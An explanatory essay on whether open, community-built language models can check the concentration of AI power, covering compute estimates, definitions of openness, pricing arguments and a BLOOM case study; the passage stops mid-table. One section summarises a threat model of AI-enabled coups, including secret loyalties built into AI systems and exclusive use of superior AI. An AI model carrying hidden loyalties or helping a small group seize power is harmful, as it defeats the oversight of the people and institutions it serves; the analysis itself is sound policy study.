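# Can open, community-led model building counter the centralisation of AI capability?

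## What is community-led model building?

Community-led model building means developing AI models, mostly large language models, through projects that outsiders can join and that do not exist mainly to serve one company's products. Participants include volunteers, university researchers, non-profits and public computing centres. The projects publish what they make. Examples include BLOOM, which an international group of volunteers released in 2022, and Marin, which began at Stanford University. Most of the strongest language models are closed models, which a company trains with its own staff, keeps on servers it controls, and sells access to. Supporters of community projects hope that this work will keep a handful of companies from holding all of the most capable AI.

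### What a model consists of, and what it costs to train

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers inside the function are called weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it by training it further. Small models have about a billion weights, while large ones have hundreds of billions or more.

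Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, developers feed the model trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the model predicts that text better. The resulting base model can continue a passage but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers make it usable by training it on sample requests with good answers, then on judgements of its own answers. They also teach it to reason through problems and use tools.

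Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that all this takes. For an ordinary language model a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to filling gaps in a database of AI models, explains why training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token. The model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to process a token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. If developers go through the same text several times, the operations in each pass are included in the total.

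The European Commission (2025), which needs such estimates to apply the EU's AI Act, gives several small examples in its guidelines, including a model with 1.54 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter, each token takes 9.24 billion operations, and the full run takes about 1.66 × 10²³ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. A thousand of them running at half that speed, the upper end of what Epoch AI considers typical, would finish the run in about four days.

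Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which have much of their network divided into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the rule counts only the parameters active for each token, because the others do no computation on it. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters with 13 billion active at a time, on 17 trillion tokens, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. That gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overestimate the compute about thirtyfold.

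Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute training takes. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as the Commission's small example, but it was trained on so much less text that Epoch AI puts its training at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, little more than twice as much as the example. The rule also doesn't cover the work before the final run. The Commission expressly excludes exploratory research and failed data experiments from its count, but a developer has to pay for those too, so a team that can afford the final run may not be able to afford the experiments needed to do it well.

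### Three meanings of "open"

People call a model "open" when anyone may download its weights, when its developers have published how they made it, or when outsiders could help make it. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model. The Chinese company published the weights and described its training methods but did not disclose the training data, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares such a release to a cake without its recipe. You can ice the cake, but the ingredients are already baked in.

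A model can be fully open without being built by a community. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is fully open, meaning that Ai2 released its weights, training data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index, which treats openness as a matter of degree, rates OLMo as much more open than Meta's Llama, for which little beyond the weights is available. But Ai2's own staff build OLMo, and Marcus's other example of full openness, Nemotron, comes from the chip company Nvidia.

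BLOOM belongs to the class with open participation, since more than a thousand volunteers had a hand in it.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has also defined open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and developers must provide what people need to do so: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information". Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from, how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any of it that is obtainable, including for a fee. Developers do not have to release the data itself.

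The security technologist Bruce Schneier disputes that last concession in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argues that training data is a neural network's source code, so a definition that lets developers withhold it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, replies that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to what people can train on freely shareable data, which it expects to be a tiny niche. Who is right depends on what one wants the data for. An auditor checking whether a certain text went into the model needs the data itself. A thorough description may well be enough for someone building a rival model, which has to be as good but not identical, provided they can lawfully obtain similar material.

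Prominent releases fail even the looser standard. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none includes the data recipe the definition requires. Fully open models do exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing weights, data and training code. But the well-known releases matter a good deal because use is concentrated in a few models. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the sharing site Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). When the developers of those models withhold data and code, everyone who builds on the weights inherits choices they cannot inspect.

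### How open projects organise the work

In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) studied who builds open models, and how. From the text-generating models on Hugging Face derived from popular base models (ones that others had adapted more than a hundred times), they selected the 250 with the most downloads over the previous thirty days. Community-driven projects were absent from the list, so the researchers, who knew that such projects existed, added several by hand. A month of downloads on one site is a rough measure of use, but it suggests that the most widely used models came from other kinds of developers.

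The team then interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes each. One researcher sorted each transcript by theme and another reviewed the result. New high-level themes had stopped appearing by the tenth interview, but the team continued to 17 for variety. The sample leans towards successful, well-known projects. The team did not interview volunteers or users separately, so the evidence on how much say volunteers have comes mostly from the people in charge.

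Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five types:

| Who leads | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | Company staff; most outsiders come in after release |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence for partners and donors |
| Several institutes together | OpenGPT-X, with ten German organisations | The partners, under a grant agreement that divides the work |
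| A non-profit with volunteers | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core team for the main model and tools; volunteers for their own side projects |
| A company with volunteers | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the final say at the sponsoring company |

These categories are not always clearly separated. The researchers list Aya, a multilingual project from the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, under non-profits in one place and under companies in another.

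Even the volunteer projects, at the opposite end of this range from company control, are only partly controlled by their communities. SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, has about 3,500 passive and 100 active members in its online community. Members have built data-collection tools and given more than 60,000 answers to surveys on toxic language, but the founders make the critical decisions about training. SpeakLeash also started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a French company's model. Six of the fourteen projects list a base model that another organisation pretrained. A community can adapt such a model to Polish, Thai or a group of African languages at a small part of the cost of training one from scratch, but it then depends on a company for pretraining, the most expensive stage.

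The researchers found that most "open" models are developed in private and become open on the day of release. Secrecy is part of the reason. An interviewee at Ai2, which publishes more than almost anyone, said that organisations guard their pretraining and post-training methods closely, which makes formal collaboration hard even though informal talk is easy. Developers are also reluctant to share datasets that cost them a lot to prepare, and copyright makes sharing more complicated.

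Other obstacles would remain even if everyone shared their secrets. A training run uses scarce machines for weeks, and a partner who joins late can upset the whole plan, so the team has to agree on partners and experiments before it starts. Security rules often keep outsiders off the machines. Few people have the skills to train a model. The SpeakLeash interviewee doubted that Poland had many more experts at the required level, and thought that involving 300 people in the training would only make it less efficient. Many projects also end before partnerships can form. An interviewee from the Chinese company Ant Group described open AI projects that disappear after a month or two.

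Model building is harder to divide among contributors than ordinary open-source software development. Programmers can repair different parts of a large program more or less independently, but a pretraining run produces one set of weights from one recipe, and nobody can fix one part of the weights afterwards without affecting the rest. Contributors do better on work that comes in separate pieces, such as test questions, translations, datasets for post-training, or software tools. Linåker and colleagues found that collaboration was narrow and selective during pretraining and much broader after release, when anyone can take the weights and adapt them. Outsiders therefore have the least influence over pretraining, the stage that most determines how capable the model will be.

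A few groups have tried to open that stage too. EleutherAI began as a grassroots effort to recreate OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the open, and later produced the Pythia models, a training library called GPT-NeoX, and a widely used set of tools for testing models. The BigScience Workshop pursued the same aim on a far larger scale. Hugging Face coordinated it, and its volunteers built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Marin makes more of its process public. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares the whole course of the research along with the finished model. It takes contributions through the same public code-review process that software projects use. This openness removes the secrecy but does not by itself make machines and experts less scarce.

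### The question

Centralisation of capability means that few organisations can build, run or withdraw the strongest models. The cost of building keeps most others out. Smith and colleagues point out that as models grow, the expense of training, deploying and maintaining them favours whoever already has computers, data and money. The owner of a closed model decides where it runs and sets the price, and customers have no copy to use if the owner changes the model or ends access. On 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models in a ranking that Mozilla reproduces were all closed.

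Publishing a model's weights weakens a company's power to withdraw the model, because the company cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. It does not change who has the power to build models. Publishing the recipe spreads the knowledge of how to build one, but not the machines needed to do it. Open participation gives more people practice in the work and perhaps some say over it. None of this helps much if the resulting model is too weak for the job. The question is therefore whether people who build AI together and give it away can make it good enough to be an alternative for anyone whom a leading company refuses, overcharges or cuts off.

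## Why would community-built models check concentrated power, and when would they fail to?

A community project could limit the leading companies' power without building the best model. Supporters have several reasons for thinking so. Arguments about open AI often mix these reasons together, though some depend on having a strong model and others hardly do.

### How an open model could limit a leading company

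The most familiar reason is price. Three providers account for roughly 88% of the AI that US enterprises call through online interfaces for their working products, according to Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). That count probably misses companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, but it suggests how few sellers most customers deal with. A good alternative that customers can download puts pressure on those sellers' prices even if nobody switches, as long as the sellers believe customers could.

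The same threat can improve other terms. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter signed in July 2026 by Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and many others, argues that organisations want to avoid lock-in, where leaving a provider means losing the knowledge and capabilities they have built up with it. Privacy matters more to some users. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in AI tools, argues that a company running a closed model can read what users type, and governments can ask the company for it. A dissident planning a protest may therefore have no safe way to use such a model. For all this to work, users need a model they would switch to, an affordable place to run it, and a way to move their work across.

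An open model can also protect users against losing access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including the company's foreign staff. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic restored access to Fable about two and a half weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). If customers had already downloaded the model files, neither the company nor the department could have switched those copies off.

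Customers could still use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which kept running, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. An open model would have helped only the people for whom it was better than those two. It would have mattered far more if the order had covered every American closed model, and customers outside the United States now have some reason to plan for such an order.

An open model protects users against being cut off only if they download it beforehand and have machines that whoever cuts them off does not control. They also need a licence that lasts, and Meta's licence for Llama is explicitly revocable, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public*. Even with a lasting licence, users will fall further behind the leaders every month unless someone keeps releasing new models they can download.

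Companies can also withdraw access partially, in ways that are hard to notice. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) recalls an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects more to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make than to the policy itself. People who run their own copy of a model at least know that nobody has changed it without their knowledge.

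Another reason is outside scrutiny. The letter's signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while many teams can examine an open model and repair its flaws. Konwinski compares this to aviation and medicine, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Outsiders who have a model's weights can test its behaviour and look at its internal workings, but they usually need the training data and code as well to find out why it behaves as it does. They also need time and computers. What they learn about an open model applies to a closed one only if its developers built it in a similar way. Scrutiny probably limits the leading companies mainly by teaching regulators and customers what to ask of them.

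Open projects might also help more people learn how to build a model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects open models to let more people do AI research without relying on a handful of rich companies, which would make extreme concentration less likely. Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the most advanced systems only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. People who have the skills but work outside those laboratories can advise governments, staff public projects or start rival companies.

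However, downloading a model does not teach anyone to build one. Slater and Masiello (2023) note in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?* that people who adapt a pretrained model remain bound by its makers' design choices. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people who hold open weights can use the model but not improve it. This is about right for pretraining but too strong for post-training, which outsiders do regularly. To spread the scarcer skills of pretraining, a project has to let people take part in the training itself. It also has to keep some of them, because closed companies can hire anyone it has taught.

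Finally, a community can build for people whom companies neglect. The research centre AI Sweden initially built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Nordic languages, according to Tan and colleagues, one of whom works there. A model's values can be as much of a problem as its command of a language. Smith and colleagues argue that whoever chooses the training data and the rules for acceptable answers has the power to encode values. Their example is DeepSeek, which users found would not discuss Tiananmen Square. A community that wants to make different choices needs enough text in its language, speakers who can judge the results, and control over the training.

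### The capability objection

Critics reply that most of this holds only if the open model is good. A company has power over its customers because it can offer or refuse something they cannot get elsewhere, and an open model that fails at the task does not change that. The company still has no reason to lower its price, and a customer who loses access has no useful alternative. Leading companies also keep improving their models, so a community project has to reach a useful level and then keep up as that level rises, against competitors with far more money.

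A small example with invented numbers shows how the limit on price depends on quality. Suppose a closed model is worth 100 to a user for some piece of work. An open model is worth 80 for the same work and costs 10 to run, which leaves the user with 70. The user will pay for the closed model only if it leaves them at least as well off, so the seller can charge at most 30. If the open model is worth only 20, it leaves 10 after running costs, and the limit rises to 90. In general:

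highest price = value of closed model − value of open model + cost of running the open model

Without any alternative the limit would be 100, so the weak model lowers it by a tenth and the strong one by more than two thirds. Actual prices may be below the limit the formula gives, because closed companies also compete with one another. A community model lowers the limit only if it is the best alternative available. If a company has already released the weights of a model worth 80 that costs 10 to run, a community model worth 75 with the same running cost does not lower the limit any further.

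If the closed model improves until it is worth 150 while the better open model stays at 80, the price ceiling rises from 30 to 80. A user who pays the full 80 still gains 150 − 80 = 70, the same as before, so the seller captures the whole improvement. An open model that stops improving can therefore protect users' existing gains without giving them any share of later ones.

Users also differ, and an open model that satisfies most of them may do nothing for the rest. Suppose the open model is worth 80 to the half of users with ordinary tasks and 20 to the half with difficult ones, and the closed seller, whose own costs are negligible, must set one price for all. At 30 everyone buys, which brings in 30 per user. At 90 only users with difficult tasks buy, which brings in an average of 45 per user. The seller will therefore charge 90. Users with ordinary tasks still get a cheap open model, but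 those with difficult tasks pay nearly as much as they would if the open model didn't exist.

The insurance weakens in the same way. If the seller cuts a user off, the user falls back on 70 with the strong open model and on 10 with the weak one. Gladstein, an enthusiast for open weights, runs into this problem with privacy. Models small enough to run on a phone keep a dissident's plans private, but he concedes that they are too weak to run the personal agents activists need.

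The other reasons hold up better because they don't depend on replacing a leading model. Researchers can learn a great deal from a weak model if they have everything that went into it. In late May 2025, according to Tan and colleagues, EleutherAI's Pythia had about 900,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, against 29,000 for Ai2's OLMo 2-7B, even though Pythia was about two years old and far weaker. Automated downloads can inflate such figures, but scientists clearly still use old models that they can study thoroughly. However, they cannot use weak models to study behaviour that appears only in strong ones, such as advanced hacking.

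A team that trains a modest model also practises some of the skills needed to build a large one. It still has to clean data, choose a recipe and find out why a run went wrong, but it won't meet the problems that arise only on many thousands of chips. Konwinski accepts that even a well-funded research commons will not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes scarcity will push researchers towards designs those laboratories overlook. That could happen, though he gives no example.

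In a neglected language, a local model only has to be better than what speakers can already get, which may be very little. This advantage may not last. Once a company's next general model writes good Swedish, the only reasons to choose a weaker local model are its values or who controls it.

So the objection most weakens the case for price competition and insurance, which are also the quickest ways to restrain a company. Scrutiny and skills work more slowly, by improving regulation or helping future rivals emerge. If a company's product has no substitute, customers won't leave this year just because outsiders can inspect a different model.

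### When "good enough" is enough

How capable a rival model must be depends on the work. Slater and Masiello distinguish markets where customers compare models with one another from those where a model only has to reach a certain level of quality, after which sellers compete on other things, such as marketing. A program that already sorts invoices correctly gains little from a more capable model. The signatories of the Microsoft-hosted letter want organisations to save the most capable models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

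For work of this kind, open models' lag only delays users' power to bargain. If a closed model can do the job today and open models stay a year behind, users will have an open model that can do it in about a year.

A community-built model may never become good enough for competitive work, because opponents' models keep improving too. The same job can include both competitive and non-competitive tasks. A lawyer who wants a contract summarised just needs an accurate summary, but a lawyer arguing against an opponent with a better model may lose because of the difference between the models.

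Cyber conflict is a clear case, because someone defending a network has to find its flaws before an attacker does and so needs a model roughly as good as the attacker's. The letter's signatories use this as an argument for open weights. The argument holds against attackers who also have only open models. If the attacker is a government or company with a better closed model, the defender remains exposed to flaws the open model cannot find. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, as Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. That delay would be short for routine office work, but it gives an attacker with the better model months to use flaws that the defender's model may miss. Volunteer projects are further behind than the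 leading open-weight models, most of which come from companies.

In AI research, a lead can grow by itself. If a better model makes its owner's researchers faster, they will build the next one sooner, and competitors with older models will fall further behind. The owner can also refuse to help competitors, which is why Anthropic's policy on worse answers was so sensitive. An open model would give those competitors a research assistant that nobody could take away or secretly weaken. It could slow the growth of the lead, but it would not let them catch up unless it were about as good as the model the leader uses internally, which may be better than anything on sale. Kahn notes that when Anthropic first announced Mythos, it said the model was too dangerous to release broadly.

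The most serious contest is for political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Coups have failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems can do that work, a small group no longer needs their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have sole use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

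An open model most directly counters a small group's sole use of strong AI capabilities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers share such capabilities with several independent parties. A community model could provide them without anyone's permission, but only if it were close to the leading models. A model that is good at drafting letters would not stop a group with a decisive advantage in hacking. A community model might do more against secret loyalties. A published record of the training data and each stage of training gives inspectors a better chance of finding tampering, so a government might prefer such a model for sensitive work. The model would still have to meet the ordinary threshold of being good enough for that work. Open models also would not stop a president from ordering an army to install AI systems that obey the president.

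Two competing groups with identical model weights would still be very unequal if one could run a million copies and the other only a hundred.

### Who owns the computers

That inequality leads to a second objection, which would apply even to an excellent open model. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, grant that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them, and allow some auditing. But they argue that this is not enough to produce democratic access or meaningful competition, because the resources needed to build such a model, or to run it for many people, stay almost entirely with big companies.

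Widder and colleagues go further and argue that some companies use openness to entrench themselves. Investing in open projects lets these companies set the standards others follow and benefit from contributors' unpaid work. Talk of openness also strengthens their position when governments consider regulation. Smith and colleagues point to PyTorch, a free toolkit for building neural networks. Although anyone may use it, whoever controls it can influence which designs and working methods researchers adopt by default.

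Control of distribution matters in the same way. Community projects depend on Hugging Face to reach users, and most people find their models there. According to Gladstein, Nvidia, which makes the hardware most of these projects train on, has acquired the site.

In the invented example, the 10 that a user spends on running the open model goes to whoever owns the machines. If a few cloud companies could raise that charge to 40, the better open model would leave the user with only 40, and the closed seller could charge 60 instead of 30. A company that sold both cloud computing and a closed model would gain on both. Cloud companies could raise the charge this much only if users had few other places to run the model, so the number of independent hosts matters almost as much as the number of good models.

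The list of signatories to the July 2026 letter fits the critique fairly well. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, so all of them can profit when free models increase demand for computing. That doesn't make the letter wrong, since customers who pay less for AI gain even if Nvidia does too, and EleutherAI and Mozilla, which have no chips to sell, also signed. But the companies' enthusiasm suggests that open weights may weaken the sellers of models while strengthening the sellers of computing. Widder and colleagues have a good case that openness alone leaves the power of computing sellers in place. Their argument is weaker evidence on whether customers would be better off without open models, and the pricing example suggests that they would not.

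Tan and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis and propose a remedy. They write that weights are "inert" until someone pays for computers, post-training and a usable service, so people still depend on private providers to use open models. They want public bodies and non-profits to pay for hosting and post-training as well as pretraining, under institutions that answer to the public. A shared service could also gather the user feedback that developers need to improve a model, which is now scattered among many separate hosts. A small version exists in the United States, where the National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers run large open models and examine their internals without owning the hardware.

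One objection to this plan is that commercial hosts already run open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues answer that a company can end such a service or change its terms at any time. Another objection is that public technology projects tend to be slow and prone to capture by special interests. Their answer to this is weaker, because they cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, none of which had to keep up with commercial rivals that replaced their products every few months.

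Public ownership also creates a problem for the insurance argument, because a government cut off Fable and Mythos. If a model runs only on one state's computers, that state could cut off access to it. The risk is lower if several countries share the work, as in the "Airbus for AI" proposal that Tan and colleagues mention, named after the European aircraft maker. Users would still be wise to keep their own copies.

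Public money could also help the companies it is meant to restrain. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and others would benefit if governments paid for running open models. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, therefore recommends that governments attach conditions to their funding, such as open licences and public oversight. It also recommends much stronger antitrust enforcement. According to the essay, openness works only alongside such measures.

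Slater and Masiello (2023) similarly conclude from the history of software that an open alternative can restrain powerful companies without replacing them. Mozilla's open-source Firefox improved the browser market and gave people another choice, yet a few companies still dominate it. Google's Android is open source, but Google keeps considerable control over its development, and governments have brought antitrust cases over the markets around it. They think the effect of open alternatives in AI depends partly on policy: public datasets (especially in languages other than English), public computing resources, and rules that small developers can afford to follow.

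The answer depends on policy, and different policies address different problems. Datasets help with neglected languages, while access to large computers lets more people learn how to train models. Public hosting lowers running costs, but it cannot make up for a weak model. In the invented example, if governments ran the open model free of charge and it were still worth only 20, the closed seller could charge 80.

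## What did BLOOM show about building a large model collectively?

Volunteers in the BigScience Workshop built BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in July 2022. The organisers knew of no earlier open collaboration in machine learning on that scale. BLOOM and its competitors are long out of date, but the participants recorded their work so fully that the project is still good evidence of what a large group can do once it has a big enough computer.

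### How BigScience worked

The idea came from conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French public bodies GENCI, which owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, which runs it. *BigScience*, by Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), describes the project from the inside. Companies were training most large models in private, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models might harm. EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China building such models. The organisers applied for a large grant of computing time and promised openness, inclusion and responsibility in return.

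More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could identify only 365 who contributed directly to the released work. The rest presumably watched or helped in ways that left no record. Participants came from 38 countries and organised themselves into working groups, which grew in number from 10 to 30. Some designed the model or kept the training software running, while others gathered data, wrote tests, drafted an ethical charter or studied the law. The groups decided by consensus, which meant addressing the concerns of everyone who was affected or had relevant expertise before moving on.

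Consensus takes time, and the supercomputer was available only for a fixed period. Ideally the volunteers would have agreed on rules for handling data, then looked for sources, then cleaned the text and analysed it. With the date of the training run already set, they had to do much of this at the same time. When a decision couldn't wait, Hugging Face often used its own resources to settle it, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without that help. Two of the company's employees also managed the programme, one full-time.

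BigScience never became a legal entity. That made it easier for researchers at companies to join without formal approval from their managers, but it also meant the project couldn't pay contributors or buy licences for data. In a survey at the end of the project, most of the suggested changes were for more steering, earlier entry and more funding. Almost 70% of respondents said they would join a follow-up, but only 24 people responded, and the most committed people were probably the most likely to respond.

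Akiki and colleagues concede that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model, with the engineers, a few of the design groups and some people to filter an existing collection of web pages. BigScience needed its hundreds of contributors to meet its aims of inclusion and responsibility, but it did not need most of them to make the model capable.

### The data and the training run

The volunteers had most influence over the training data, a corpus called ROOTS. The project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). Any three or more fluent speakers could add another if they promised to choose its sources and guide the cleaning. Speakers also set the filters that removed spam and other text not written for human readers from their own language's data. Participants identified 252 sources, many of them at hackathons.

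ROOTS contained 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English made up 30% of it, while Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, had only 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel. The volunteers' own sources did not supply enough text, so BigScience took 38% of the corpus from OSCAR, a filtered collection of web pages.

BLOOM is partly open by current definitions. BigScience published the weights, the code and a detailed account of the data, but it could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS because of licences and privacy. The model's licence also forbids thirteen kinds of use, so BLOOM would probably fail the Open Source Initiative's later definition, which requires that anyone be free to use the system.

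The volunteers divided the work among themselves, but all the training took place on one supercomputer, Jean Zay. Contributors to the later Covenant-72B instead connected their own computers over the internet. BigScience used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months and recorded 1,082,990 compute hours. That is 117 days per chip, slightly longer than the stated period, but the total may include the 32 chips held in reserve, which would reduce the figure to 108 days.

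BLOOM's final training run went well technically. One or two chips failed in a typical week, but spare machines took over automatically and the team saved its progress every three hours. Training became unstable only once and quickly recovered. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that this run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from all the project's computing. Trial runs, evaluation and other work caused the rest.

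### How well BLOOM performed

Coding gives the least flattering comparison. Le Scao and colleagues used a set of programming problems called HumanEval and counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's attempts passed the tests. They set BLOOM beside published results for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and for Codex, a family of OpenAI models with extra training on code:

| Model | Parameters | Solved in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
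|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (small) | 0.7 billion | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 15.4% | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 15.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% |
| Codex (large) | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

With a single attempt at each programming problem, BLOOM only matched GPT-NeoX, a model about a ninth of its size. A specialised Codex model less than a two-hundredth of BLOOM's size did slightly better than both. BLOOM's size did help somewhat, since it pulled ahead of GPT-NeoX when given more attempts, but it trailed the larger Codex model by a wide margin at every number of attempts. The share of code in the training data doesn't explain the tie with GPT-NeoX, because it was similar for both models, at about 11% in BLOOM's corpus, ROOTS, and 13% in GPT-NeoX's, the Pile.

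BLOOM did better at translation. Given one example to follow, it scored 40.3 from Arabic into English on the Flores-101 test, against 25.5 for M2M-100, a dedicated translation model. (The scores measure overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.) BLOOM scored lower than M2M-100 from English into Vietnamese, 28.5 to 35.1. From English into Yoruba it scored 2.6, which is close to useless, though M2M-100 scored only 2.2. The version of M2M-100 in this test had only 615 million parameters, so beating it was not a major achievement. On another test, from English into French, M2M-100 scored 43.8 and BLOOM 34.2.

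On general English tasks, Le Scao and colleagues compared BLOOM mainly with OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. BLOOM usually scored lower than OPT when given no example of the task and matched or beat it when given one. On most of these tasks, though, both models' average scores were close to chance.

Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter *Import AI* and co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, objected in issue 309 to the choice of OPT as a comparison. He called OPT a "pretty bad" model that made BLOOM look better than it was. An outside evaluation partly supports his objection. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same 16 main sets of English tasks, with the same prompts. BLOOM ranked near the bottom of the top ten for accuracy, roughly level with the original GPT-3, which was about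 two years old when BLOOM came out. OPT did better than both and was the most accurate open model in the study, so it was a reasonable open model to compare with BLOOM. But the comparison showed little about how far BLOOM was behind the best closed models, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which beat other models in more than 90% of head-to-head comparisons.

The ranking is only approximate. One change to the wording of a prompt cut BLOOM's score on a question-answering task from about 60% to 8.5%. An English-only evaluation also leaves out the languages BigScience had worked hardest to include. Even so, these results are hard to read as evidence that BLOOM could replace the leading models of its day.

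### Why it was not better

The best-supported explanation is that BLOOM was far too large for the amount of text BigScience had. ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, and the team added 25 billion by repeating some of the text. That gave BLOOM 366 billion tokens for its 176 billion parameters, or 2.1 tokens per parameter.

BigScience added the repeated text because of a study that appeared during the run. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find how best to use a fixed amount of training compute. They found that developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher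 across a wide range of tests. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb.

One of the study's methods was to fit a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the error that no model could avoid. The middle term is the error from having too few parameters, and the last term is the error from having too little text. Adding parameters reduces only the middle term, so enlarging a model without adding text brings smaller and smaller improvements for the money.

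Compute depends on N multiplied by D, so with a fixed budget a developer can raise one only by lowering the other. When α and β are equal, loss is lowest at D / N = (B / A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives values that produce the familiar ratio of about 20, with B equal to 2.85 times A and α equal to 0.35. The formula does not include compute, so the same ratio can serve for small and large budgets.

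BLOOM's training took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations (6 × 176 billion parameters × 366 billion tokens). At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. That model would have been much cheaper to run and probably better. Le Scao and colleagues hosted BLOOM on a cloud machine with 16 graphics chips, a serious expense for anyone hoping to use it in place of a paid service.

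Choosing a smaller model would not have been enough for BigScience. It would also have needed more than three times as much text as ROOTS contained, and hundreds of people had already struggled for a year to collect ROOTS on time.

Most companies had made the same mistake, as the figures in Hoffmann and colleagues' study show when BLOOM is added to them:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
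|---|---|---|---|---|
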